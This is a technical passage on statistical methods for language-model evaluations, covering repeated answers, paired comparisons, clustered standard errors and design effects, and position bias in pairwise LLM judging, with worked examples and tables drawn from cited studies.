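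The same principle applies to the bootstrap. Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026) compares several ways of resampling repeated answers, using a simulated model that sorts inputs into four categories. One resamples the inputs and keeps all the answers to each input together, which matches the calculation above. Another also resamples the answers within each input to try to capture the model's randomness. This counts the randomness twice, because it already contributes to the variation among the inputs' averages. A third replaces the answers to each input with the most common one, so it measures the accuracy of a majority vote rather than of a single answer.

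The variance of the averages is $D + P/K$, so an estimate of $D$ has to subtract $P/K$. If two models have the same chance of success on every problem, $d$ is zero, but their averages over five answers will still differ. To check how much this matters, Wang drew five answers per problem from a much larger collection of real answers to MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Without the correction, estimates of the variance components for a pair of models had errors of around 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems.

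### Reporting only the spread between runs

Another common approach is to run the whole evaluation several times and calculate a standard error from the spread of the overall scores. This standard error leaves out data noise because the items stay the same. In Miller's example, the error bar for an average of four runs is 58% as wide as it should be for a claim about similar items. With more runs it shrinks towards zero, while the correct error bar levels off.

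Messing lists several evaluations that report intervals of this kind. MLE-bench and PaperBench, which test AI systems on machine-learning research tasks, give the standard error across runs. OpenAI's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, report intervals computed by resampling the attempts at each problem and acknowledge that these can be too narrow. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that models do by typing computer commands, also treats its tasks as fixed. Its published intervals don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. In Messing's reanalysis, the intervals overlap for all 16 pairs, but they also allow for differences between harnesses, so leaving out data noise explains only part of the change. Messing recommends treating intervals based only on reruns as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

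Retraining a model and testing it on the same items has the same limitation. In *When +1% Is Not Enough*, Du (2025) trained two versions of a small news classifier three times each and tested them on a fixed set of headlines. One version was ahead by 1.03 points on average, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.20. That interval reflects how much the gap changed with retraining, but it doesn't measure how the gap would change with other headlines.

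The spread between a few overall scores is also a poor estimate of prediction noise. Wang compares two ways of estimating this noise from five answers to each of 100 questions, where each answer has a 50% chance of being correct. One uses the variance of the five overall scores, and the other averages the variance within each question. The first estimate is typically off by about 70% and the second by about 3%, so the first has about 500 times the variance. The second method is the better choice for anyone with item-level results, even when the claim concerns only these exact items.

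### Lowering the temperature

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero, the model always picks the most probable one. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove prediction noise, unless the aim is to study the model at the lower setting.

Miller's counterexample is a set of true-or-false questions that a model answers with one token. At a temperature of 1, the model's chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so $D$ is 1/12 and $P$ is 1/6. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives the answer it considers more likely, so it always gets a question right if its chance was above 50% and always gets the others wrong. $P$ falls to zero, but $D$ rises to 1/4. With one answer per question, the total variance is 1/4 at either temperature, so lowering the temperature doesn't narrow the error bar. Averaging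 several answers per question would reduce the variance toward 1/12 at a temperature of 1, but at zero the repeated answers are identical and the variance stays at 1/4.

Lowering the temperature can also change the score. If the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly across questions from 1/3 to 1, accuracy is 67% at a temperature of 1 and 75% at zero, and $D$ is about five times as large at zero. The error bar at zero then applies to the model's accuracy at zero, not its accuracy at 1.

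Wang found a similar shift in real results on CRUXEval, a test of whether models can work out what short programs do. Prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but the total was about the same. When models reasoned in writing before answering, however, prediction noise was still larger at the low temperature. A temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical runs either. Messing cites research in which differences in computing infrastructure caused accuracy at that setting to vary with a standard deviation of up to nine points.

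### Which noise is larger in practice

Miller explains why averaging helps but not how much it is likely to help on real evaluations. Wang provides some figures, drawn from the same comparisons of every pair of models that produced the rule of thumb for paired standard errors. These comparisons use millions of question-level results from public leaderboards and controlled experiments. Where models had answered each question more than once, Wang split the paired variance into its two parts, using about 1,000 answers per problem from each model on MATH500.

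A paired standard error is for the difference between two models, so it doesn't give each model its own error bar on a leaderboard. Some leaderboards therefore compare every model with the same reference model. But when two similar models are both very different from the reference, their error bars greatly overstate the noise in the gap between them. Comparing every pair directly avoids this problem.

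Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in these paired comparisons, at least at temperatures of 0.7 to 1. On MATH500, the data standard error between different models was typically less than half the prediction standard error, so averaging repeated answers could remove more than 80% of the variance. Wang attributes this to pairing, which removes most of the data noise between similar models, while their answers still vary a good deal from run to run.

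On HumanEval, with accuracy near 50%, the figures are roughly these:

| Analysis | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 5.5 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing or averaging alone shrinks the error bar modestly, but using both shrinks it by a factor of about three to six. With neither, the variance (the squared standard error) is about 30. Averaging removes the roughly 14 that comes from prediction noise and leaves the 16 from data noise, for a standard error of about 4. Pairing reduces the data noise to between 1 and 4 but leaves the prediction noise, so the standard error is again about 4. Using both leaves a variance of about 1 to 4, or a standard error of about 1 to 2.

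The two training runs on 500 software problems, from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, show the effect on an actual decision. Both runs started from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a model partway through training. The paired gap of 1.7 standard errors, with one answer per problem, was not significant (p = 0.09). Wang then averaged each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints from each run, and the gap became 3.5 standard errors (p = 0.0005). If all the noise had been prediction noise, averaging five results would have multiplied the 1.7 by $\sqrt{5}$, giving 3.8, so little of it can have been data noise. (Strictly, the 3.5 applies to the average of five slightly different models and not to the final one.)

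A *training curve*, which plots the score at each checkpoint, shows this kind of noise as wobbles in the line. The wobbles don't show data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, because every checkpoint answers the same ones. Two clearly separated curves are therefore not generally enough to show that one run is better. They were a reasonable guide here only because data noise was so small.

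Wang's finding, like the rule of thumb, is untested on graded scores. The measurements also treat questions as independent, although several of the evaluations, including SWE-bench, contain groups of related questions, according to Wang's online results page. Allowing for those groups would widen the intervals and increase data noise's share of the total, because related questions don't average out as quickly as independent ones. Prediction noise may therefore be less dominant on SWE-bench than measured.

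### What the average measures

Averaging many answers estimates how often a single answer is right, which is not always what researchers want to measure. Wang gives the example of two models, one with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and the other with a 90% chance. If each model answers many times and submits its most common answer, both score almost 100%.

The ranking of two models can even reverse when each gets many attempts at a question. Suppose model A has a 10% chance of solving any question on each attempt, while model B always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. B averages 50% and A averages 10%. But if a reliable checker can pick out right answers, as in formal mathematics, A will eventually solve every question, while B will still solve only half.

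Enough averaging can also make a trivial gap statistically significant. If two models have 60% and 61% chances of answering each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, the standard error of the gap is 7 points with one answer per question. The expected gap is the same on every question, so the paired data variance is zero, and enough repeats can make the standard error arbitrarily small. The 1-point gap would then be significant whether or not it matters in practice.

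### When repeats are worth the cost

Messing's conclusion seems to contradict Wang's. Messing used MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, to simulate different ways of estimating a model's accuracy with a fixed number of calls. Asking every question three times with the same prompt produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the calls on new questions first, then on different wordings once the questions ran out. Messing concluded that the repeats had added hardly any information.

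Part of the explanation is the fixed budget. If a model gives $B$ answers in total, $K$ of them to each item, there are only $B/K$ items. Substituting this into the formula for the variance gives

$$\frac{D + P/K}{B/K} = \frac{KD + P}{B}$$

This variance increases with $K$, so new items are at least as good as repeats if they are available and cost no more. The loss of precision from repeats depends on $D$. When $P$ is negligible, asking every question three times triples the variance and multiplies the error by 1.7, consistent with Messing's result. Wang's comparisons use a fixed set of items, so repeats don't take the place of new ones.

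The other likely explanation is pairing. Messing estimated one model's accuracy, where $D$ includes all the variation in difficulty, whereas Wang compared models on the same items, where most of that variation should cancel. If so, averaging should help far more with a paired gap than with a single score on the same evaluation. Wang's results page allows a direct check on two sets of software problems, with standard errors in percentage points:

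| | One answer per problem | Unlimited answers | Variance removed by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, one model | 2.2 | 1.8 | 33% |
| SWE-bench Verified, paired gap | 1.9 | 0.22 | 99% |
| SWE-bench Pro, one model | 1.6 | 1.3 | 34% |
| SWE-bench Pro, paired gap | 1.5 | 0.25 | 97% |

The difference is what the explanation predicts. On SWE-bench Verified, the data variance of an unpaired gap would be 2 × 1.8², or about 6.5. With pairing it is 0.22², or about 0.05, so pairing removes about 99% of it. This reduction is probably near the extreme, though. The figures resemble Wang's for checkpoints that share a starting point, so the models may be closely related.

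Messing's results suggest a weaker version of the same effect on MMLU. Differences in difficulty shared by all the models made up about 80% of the variance in average accuracy, and pairing would cancel these. Another 10.5% came from items that were harder for some models than for others, and this would remain. The 10.5% is for an average over three models, so for a single model this part is about three times as large relative to the shared part. By this rough calculation, pairing would remove about 70% of the data variance, leaving a much larger share than on SWE-bench.

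So pairing explains a large part of the disagreement, and the fixed budget explains much of the rest. Messing didn't test repeats in a paired comparison on MMLU. Repeats might still add little there if the models nearly always choose the same option each time they are asked a question.

For the same total number of answers, new items give more precision than repeated answers even with pairing, but the advantage can be tiny. At the variances in the SWE-bench Verified table, collecting five answers per problem instead of using five times as many problems would increase the paired variance by only about 5%. If the data standard error were half the prediction standard error, which is an upper figure for MATH500, the increase would be 80%. Writing and checking a new software problem usually costs much more than running an old one again, so repeats can easily be the cheaper way to reach a given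 precision.

### Repeats that are only copies

Repeated answers help only if the model generates each one separately. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) describes a study of 350,000 scores from language-model judges, in which each judge was supposed to score every answer three times. However, the service that passed requests to the models was storing responses and returning copies when a request was repeated. At first, 99.8% of the repeat sets were identical to the last character, and the judges appeared perfectly consistent. Anand noticed the problem because the study had logged an identifier for every response.

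Faulty settings can have a similar effect. Wang found that some Llama models gave more uniform answers than expected when run with vLLM, a program for serving language models, and suspects that the configuration was the cause.

If every "repeat" is a copy of the same answer, averaging within items and taking the variance across items still gives a correct error bar, the same as for a single run. Pooling five copies as if they were separate items makes the error bar less than half as wide as it should be, and calculating it from the spread between runs gives zero. Before relying on repeats, an analyst should turn off response caching and check that the full texts of the answers differ, since two different answers can easily receive the same score.

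## Groups of related questions

Ten questions about one passage give less information about a model than ten questions about ten separate passages, because the scores all depend partly on how well the model handles that one passage. The model may misread the passage and get most of the questions wrong, or it may have seen the passage in training and get them all right. Across ten passages, such effects are more likely to average out.

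A *cluster* is a group of items whose scores tend to move together. Reading tests such as DROP, RACE and SQuAD include several questions about each passage. MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Clusters also arise when researchers generate questions automatically. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,690 multiple-choice questions generated from 118 expert-written rules about industrial equipment, an average of 57 per rule. Prompts for testing a model's safety often come from a modest number of templates, each reworded many times, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out.

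### The design effect

Suppose that every cluster has $m$ items, that each score has variance $V$, and that any two scores in the same cluster have correlation $\rho$. The variance of a cluster's total score is then $m$ variances plus a covariance of $\rho V$ for each of the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of items:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{total}) = mV + m(m-1)\rho V = mV\,[1 + (m-1)\rho]$$

For independent items it would be just $mV$. The extra factor is the *design effect*:

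$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

The statistician Leslie Kish introduced the design effect in 1965 for surveys that interview several people in each neighbourhood. It multiplies the variance, so the error bar grows by its square root. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains this for sets of texts that include several by the same person. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent items that would give the same standard error.

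Here $\rho$ is the *intra-cluster correlation*, the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. If $\rho$ is 0, the design effect is 1 and clustering makes no difference, and if it is 1, the design effect is $m$ and each cluster counts as a single item. In between, adding questions about the same passage helps less and less. If $\rho$ is 0.1, ten questions on a passage count as 5.3 independent ones and a hundred count as 9.2, and the total can never exceed ten.

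Repeated answers to one question also form a cluster, as do two judgements of the same pair of answers in opposite orders. In Miller's example of evenly spread difficulty, data noise is a third of the variance, so $\rho$ is 1/3. With ten answers per question, the design effect is 4, which is why pooling the answers made the error bar half as wide as it should be.

The formula is exact only when clusters are equal in size. It also corrects just the variance, so using the effective sample size in an exact calculation for right-or-wrong scores gives only a first approximation, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

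### The clustered standard error

With item-level scores, an analyst can allow for clusters without estimating $\rho$. The first step is to subtract the overall average from each score and add up the results within each cluster. The analyst then squares each cluster's total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of items:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (s_{i,c} - \bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

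Here $s_{i,c}$ is the score on item $i$ in cluster $c$, and $\bar{s}$ is the overall average. Miller writes the same quantity as the ordinary variance plus a product for every pair of items in the same cluster. If scores within clusters are unrelated, these products roughly cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error.

For example, suppose a model answers ten questions on each of 100 passages, and gets all ten right on half of the passages and all ten wrong on the rest. Each passage's deviations from the mean score add up to +5 or −5. The squares of these totals sum to 2,500, so the standard error is $\sqrt{2500}/1000$, or 5 percentage points, the same as for 100 independent questions. The ordinary formula, which treats all 1,000 questions as independent, gives 1.6 points.

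Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three real evaluations. The last column below is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio:

| | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Ratio | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
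| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

RACE-H has about a third as many questions as DROP but nearly three times the effective sample size. One reason is that it has only three or four questions per passage, compared with about 16 in DROP. Its questions about the same passage also seem to be less alike. If all clusters in an evaluation were the same size, these ratios would imply intra-cluster correlations of about 0.1 for RACE-H, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.5 for DROP.

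Miller concludes that the Llama 3 report's intervals for reading tests are probably too narrow. In simulations by Mandujano Reyes with 250 clusters, the clustered error averaged 1.4 to 2.1 times the ordinary one, depending on the size of the clusters and how similar their questions were. All of these ratios are for one model's score, but the ratio for the gap between two models can be very different.

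### What pairing cancels

For a comparison, the analyst applies the same formula to the paired differences. If $d_{i,c}$ is A's score minus B's score on item $i$ in cluster $c$, and $\bar{d}$ is the average difference, then

$$SE_{\text{paired, clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (d_{i,c} - \bar{d})\Big)^2}$$

So the intra-cluster correlation that matters is the correlation of the paired differences, not of the raw scores. To see why they differ, we can write each model's expected score on passage $c$ as its overall average, plus an effect $u_c$ that both models share, plus an effect of its own:

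$$A_c = \mu_A + u_c + a_c, \qquad B_c = \mu_B + u_c + b_c$$

$$A_c - B_c = (\mu_A - \mu_B) + (a_c - b_c)$$

Pairing cancels the shared effect $u_c$, so a long or badly written passage that lowers both models' scores equally doesn't change the gap between them. The difference $a_c - b_c$ remains. It is one model's particular advantage on that passage or its topic, and it affects every question on the passage.

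Suppose two models each solve 90% of the questions on half of the passages and 50% on the other half, and their results are otherwise independent. With ten questions per passage, each model's scores have an intra-cluster correlation of 0.19 and a design effect of 2.7. If the same passages are easy for both models, the paired differences have an intra-cluster correlation of zero and need no correction. But if A is better on law passages and B on medical ones, as in the earlier example, the differences have an intra-cluster correlation of 0.32 and a design effect of 3.9. Each model's own scores have the same design effect in both cases, so the correction for the gap between the models has to be calculated from the paired differences.

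A design effect calculated from raw scores can make the error bar far too wide when models are compared on the same prompts. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people in answers that cite web sources, found an intra-cluster correlation of 0.258 among answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, the design effect was 5.9, so 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. The study applied this correction when comparing different groups of prompts. It did not apply it when comparing models, where it "would correct in the wrong direction", because every model had answered every prompt and grouping by prompt made those comparisons more precise.

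The same issue affects the earlier formula for recovering a paired standard error from two separate ones and a correlation $r$. If the two separate errors are clustered, $r$ has to be the correlation between the models' total deviations on each cluster. Using the correlation between their scores on single questions would usually make the error bar too wide, because that correlation is usually lower, as random variation hides some of the difficulty the models share.

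De Silva and colleagues found that DiagnosticIQ questions from the same rule had a raw intra-cluster correlation of about 0.90, and that the effective sample size was about 130, barely more than the number of rules. When they compared leading models, a paired test that treated the questions as independent gave a p-value about a third as large as a test that treated each rule as one unit. The top three models scored within a point of each other, and the rule-level tests could not distinguish them.

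### The 1,000-item example with 100 passages

In the earlier example, A scored 78% and B scored 75% on 1,000 items. The paired standard error was 1.22 points, and the gap was significant with $z$ = 2.46. Now suppose that the items are ten questions on each of 100 passages, and that the paired differences have an intra-cluster correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the standard error becomes

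$$1.22 \times \sqrt{1.9} = 1.68 \text{ points}$$

The gap is now only 1.78 standard errors, with p = 0.075 and a 95% interval from −0.3 to 6.3 points. It is no longer significant, although neither model's answers have changed. Other correlations give these results:

| Correlation of the paired differences | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
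| 0 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 1.22 | 2.46 | 0.014 |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 690 | 1.47 | 2.04 | 0.041 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 526 | 1.68 | 1.78 | 0.075 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 270 | 2.35 | 1.28 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 3.86 | 0.78 | 0.44 |

A correlation of about 0.06 is enough to make this gap non-significant. An analyst without item-level data can use a table like this to see how much clustering would make a published result non-significant.

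### Subjects as clusters on MMLU-Pro

Kotawala measured the correlation of paired differences in the ten best models' leaderboard results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Kotawala treated each subject as a cluster, with about 859 questions on average, and compared the nine pairs of models with adjacent ranks.

The $z$ values in the table are McNemar's statistic, calculated from the published discordant counts, before and after dividing by the square root of the design effect.

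| Ranks | Gap (points) | Correlation between the models' scores | Design effect | z, ignoring subjects | z, allowing for subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 1.37 | 7.44 | 6.36 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.73 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 10.96 | 10.96 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 1.19 | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | 0.46 | 31.5 | 14.64 | 2.61 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 0.45 | 6.74 | 4.04 | 1.56 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 11.5 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
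| 7 and 8 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 4.51 | 4.51 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 1.88 | 2.69 | 1.96 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 3.52 | 0.55 | 0.29 |

The median design effect was 1.88, although the median intra-cluster correlation was only 0.001. The clusters are so large that the correlation is multiplied by more than 800 in calculating the design effect, whereas with ten questions per cluster a correlation that small would hardly matter. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, the correlation was 0.036 and the design effect was 31.5.

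The model pairs whose scores were least correlated had the largest design effects. Pairs with a correlation of at least 0.9 had design effects below 1.4, while the three pairs with correlations below 0.5 had design effects from 6.7 to 31.5. This is probably because closely related models are good at the same subjects, while models with different training are good at different ones. If so, clustering matters most in comparisons between different developers' models.

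Kotawala calls a gap unresolved if the benchmark has too few items to detect a gap of that size 80% of the time. Four of the nine pairs were unresolved when questions were treated as independent, and six when they were clustered by subject. The threshold for resolving a gap is about 2.8 standard errors, so an unresolved gap, such as the one between the fourth and fifth models, can still pass the usual 5% significance test. On that test, clustering by subject makes only the gap between the fifth and sixth models clearly non-significant, and leaves the gap between the eighth and ninth right at the 5% threshold.

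Kotawala dropped each subject in turn to check that no single one was responsible. The number of unresolved pairs stayed at six in 11 cases and fell to five when the dropped subject was health, law or psychology. Resampling the subjects gave five or six unresolved pairs in 99.9% of 1,000 trials. These checks support the calculation, but they can't show whether subjects are the right clusters.

### Which groups to treat as clusters

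The number of unresolved pairs depended heavily on the grouping. Random groups left four pairs unresolved, the same as no clustering. Splitting each subject in half left five, and grouping questions into four bands of difficulty left nine.

Random groups have no common topic, so their correlation should be about zero. The difficulty bands came from the same models' results, and nobody builds a benchmark by drawing a few difficulty levels at random, so the figure of nine is weak evidence of real uncertainty. Splitting each subject in two halves $m$ and so roughly halves the design effect. This is probably enough to tell the fourth and fifth models apart, but it assumes that the two halves of a subject are independent, which is implausible if subject affects the results at all.

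Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that correlation within groups isn't by itself a reason to cluster standard errors. If researchers draw individual questions at random from the whole population, the ordinary standard error is correct even when questions on the same topic have similar scores. Researchers need to cluster when they sample whole groups or assign a treatment group by group. In a comparison of language models, the treatment is the model. If both models answer every question, only the sampling determines whether to cluster. If each model answered questions about a different set of passages, the assignment would also be clustered, and the difficulty of the passages would no longer cancel in the difference between the models' scores.

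For sampled clusters, their formula includes an extra variance proportional to

$$(1-q)\sum_c n_c^2\,(\tau_c - \tau)^2$$

Here $q$ is the share of all clusters in the population that are in the data, $n_c$ is the size of cluster $c$, $\tau_c$ is the gap between the models in that cluster, and $\tau$ is the overall gap. This extra variance is zero if the gap is the same in every cluster, even if some clusters are harder than others for both models. It is also zero if the data include every cluster, because then $q = 1$. The analyst can estimate from the scores how much the gap varies between clusters, but not $q$. Determining $q$ requires knowing how the benchmark was built and deciding what population the claim is about.

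The need for a correction is usually clear for passages. DROP's 588 passages are a tiny fraction of those it could have included, so $q$ is close to zero and the full correction applies. The need is less clear for subject categories. A new edition of MMLU-Pro would probably cover the same 14 subjects in similar proportions. If the claim is about questions with this mix of subjects, the data include every subject, and one model's advantage in law is a lasting difference between the two models rather than sampling noise.

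The choice can greatly change the error bar. Suppose the law and medicine example has 1,000 questions on 100 passages. If each new set of passages is a random mix of the two subjects, the standard error of the gap is 4.4 points. If every set is exactly half law and half medicine, it is 1.8 points. The ordinary paired formula gives 2.2 points, which is wrong in both cases.

Abadie and colleagues show how much an unnecessary correction can widen error bars. They used census data on 2.6 million people to estimate the earnings advantage of attending college. Conventional clustering by US state gave a standard error about 23 times the ordinary one. But the data covered every state, and their own method gave an error only about three times the ordinary one.

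By this reasoning, Kotawala's correction suits the claim that one model knows more than another across academic subjects in general, including those outside MMLU-Pro. It is probably too large for the narrower claim about questions like those in the benchmark. Kotawala describes the analysis as "sensitivity, not certification", which seems right. Even for the narrower claim, a subject may contain smaller clusters that need a correction, such as questions from the same textbook.

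Clusters can also sit inside larger clusters. The SQuAD 2.0 development set has 11,873 questions on 1,204 paragraphs, but the paragraphs come from only 35 articles. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) notes that treating the paragraphs as independent would need further justification. It also found that the intra-cluster correlation depends on how answers are scored. One model's numerical score for whether a question was unanswerable had a correlation of about zero within paragraphs. The correlation rose to 0.064 when the score was replaced by a yes-or-no measure of whether it fell in the top 10%. An analyst should therefore measure the correlation on the same scores used in the comparison.

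MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, describe two common rules for choosing the level of grouping. One is to use the largest feasible groups, and the other is to use whichever level gives the largest standard error. Simulations they cite show that groups that are too small generally produce many false positives, and more as the number of observations per group grows. Groups that are too large reduce power and can also produce some false positives, especially when there are few groups. On SQuAD's development set, both rules would favour grouping questions by article rather than by paragraph, but 35 articles may be too few for a reliable estimate.

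### When there are few clusters

The clustered formula estimates a variance from one squared total per cluster, so its precision depends on the number of clusters, not the number of questions. With few clusters, the estimate is noisy and usually too small. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum. It reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to have a 5% false-positive rate actually have a rate of 8% to 12%. Clusters of very different sizes can make the problem worse.

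Two simple adjustments help. For $G$ clusters, the first multiplies the variance by $G/(G-1)$, a factor Miller's formula leaves out. The second replaces the 1.96 in the confidence interval with a larger number from the t-distribution with $G-1$ degrees of freedom. With 14 clusters, the standard error grows by 4% and 1.96 becomes 2.16. With five clusters, the standard error grows by 12% and 1.96 becomes 2.78.

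A third option is the *cluster jackknife*. The analyst leaves out one cluster at a time, recalculates the gap, and combines the results:

$$SE_{\text{jackknife}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-1}{G}\sum_c (\bar{d}_{(c)} - \bar{d})^2}$$

Here $\bar{d}_{(c)}$ is the gap computed without cluster $c$. MacKinnon and colleagues report that this method usually gives more reliable tests than the standard formula, though the tests are sometimes too cautious. It also shows whether the result depends on a single cluster.

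None of these methods can make up for a benchmark with very few clusters. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, also found that clustered intervals contain the true value less often than they should on small datasets.

### Cluster bootstraps and mixed models

To handle clusters, the paired bootstrap resamples whole passages instead of single questions. *evalci* includes a function for this. The method makes no assumption about how questions within a passage are related. But with few clusters it has the same weakness as the clustered formula, because the resamples can contain only the few passages in the data.

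MacKinnon and colleagues recommend including another version, the *wild cluster bootstrap*, in most analyses. For an average paired difference, its usual form is a permutation test that flips the signs of all the differences in a passage together and measures each gap in standard errors. Five clusters allow only 32 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, and no gap can be significant at the 5% level. Fourteen clusters allow 16,384.

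A *mixed model* is a regression that gives each language model its own average, treats the effects of clusters and questions as random draws, and estimates the variances of those effects. Mandujano Reyes recommends mixed models for comparing several language models at once, partly because they handle clusters of unequal size and show how much variance comes from each source.

The standard error from a mixed model depends on which effects the analyst includes. Mandujano Reyes first fitted the MMLU-Pro sample using a mixed model with an effect for each subject but none for each question. The standard error of the difference between two language models was 1.57 points, close to the unpaired figure. Adding an effect for each question lowered it to 1.30, close to the paired figure of 1.28.

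This fuller version still doesn't account for clustering in the gap between two language models. Its subject effect is the same for every model, like $u_c$ above, so it cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's. For the gap, the approach therefore gives essentially the ordinary paired standard error, although Mandujano Reyes presents it as a generalisation of Miller's paired clustered formula. To capture one model's advantage on a topic, the regression needs another random effect for each combination of language model and cluster.

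Fitting a mixed model can also fail without an obvious warning. In an early version of the simulation, Mandujano Reyes fitted one to weakly clustered right-or-wrong scores, and the software estimated the variance between clusters as exactly zero, so the results looked as if there were no clustering. For two language models and a good number of clusters, the paired clustered formula is simpler and needs fewer assumptions. A mixed model is more useful with many language models or several levels of grouping. Comparing its standard error for one pair of language models with the standard error from the clustered formula is an easy way to find an effect missing from the mixed model.

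## Swapping the order of answers in pairwise judging

Open-ended tasks such as essays and summaries rarely have an answer key, so researchers often compare two models on them by *pairwise judging*. They show a judge, usually another language model, a prompt with both models' answers and ask which is better. Model A scores 1 on an item if the judge picks its answer, 0 if the judge picks B's, and 1/2 for a tie. A's average score is its *win rate*, and 50% means the models are level.

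Many judges favour an answer because of where it appears, which is called *position bias*. *Counterbalancing* puts each model's answers in each position equally often, so that the bias doesn't favour one model. It also changes the standard error. If each pair is judged in both orders, treating the two judgements as independent can make the error bar too narrow or too wide.

### How large position bias is

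Researchers have known about position bias for about as long as they have used language models as judges. Zheng and colleagues reported it in the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. The same year, Peiyi Wang and colleagues proposed countering it by judging each pair again with the answers swapped, as Yagubyan recounts in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026).

The bias persists. Anand had four judges compare 12 systems with the same baseline model, GPT-4o mini, on 24 items in both orders. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. This advantage had a standard deviation of 7.3 points across systems and reached 25 points for one, though some of that spread must be chance with so few items.

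Anand compares the 8.6 points with the median improvement in published win rates, 7.0 points, and concludes that an uncontrolled order can bias a comparison by more than the effect it is meant to detect. That probably overstates the usual error. The 8.6 points are the gap between a system's win rate when it always comes first and its win rate when it always comes second, so a fixed order moves the win rate only 4.3 points from the average of the two. If a paper compares two systems' win rates against one baseline, with both systems in the same slot, the average shift cancels and only the difference between the two systems' own shifts remains. If none of the 7.3-point spread is noise, this difference has a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is still large next to a 7-point improvement.

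The bias also varies greatly from judge to judge. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench with the answers in both orders. The first answer's win rate was 0.2 percentage points away from 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Rerunning a judge in the same order does not reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical verdicts each time, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, because its preference for one slot was very stable.

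Even a single judge's position bias depends on the layout of the prompt. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked four judges to compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary 76% of the time when the article came before the summaries, but only 41% when it came after them. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. So a researcher can't safely measure a judge's bias on one task and subtract it from the results on another.

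Some of the variation between prompts is expected, because the same position bias shifts win rates much more when the two answers are closely matched. Suppose that coming first multiplies an answer's odds of winning by 1.5, and coming second divides them by 1.5. An answer with a 50% chance then wins 60% of the time in the first slot and 40% in the second, but an answer with a 95% chance wins about 97% and 93%. Consistent with this, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that judges contradicted themselves about three times as often when all the answers came from one model as when they came from models of very different ability.

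The closeness of two answers does not fully explain why verdicts depend on their order. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges given two identical plain answers called a tie every time, in both orders, but their verdicts depended on order when only one answer displayed citations. In Zarei and colleagues' data, the pairs on which judges' verdicts changed were barely more similar in content than the other pairs.

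### Four ways to order the answers

The simplest design puts A's answer first on every prompt. It takes one judgement per prompt, but A always gets whatever advantage or disadvantage comes with the first slot.

A researcher can instead toss a coin for each prompt to decide which model's answer comes first. This also takes one judgement per prompt and gives neither model a systematic advantage. The split is rarely exact, and with 500 prompts, A will usually come first on between 228 and 272 of them. For an even split, the researcher can shuffle the prompts, then put A first on half of them and B first on the rest.

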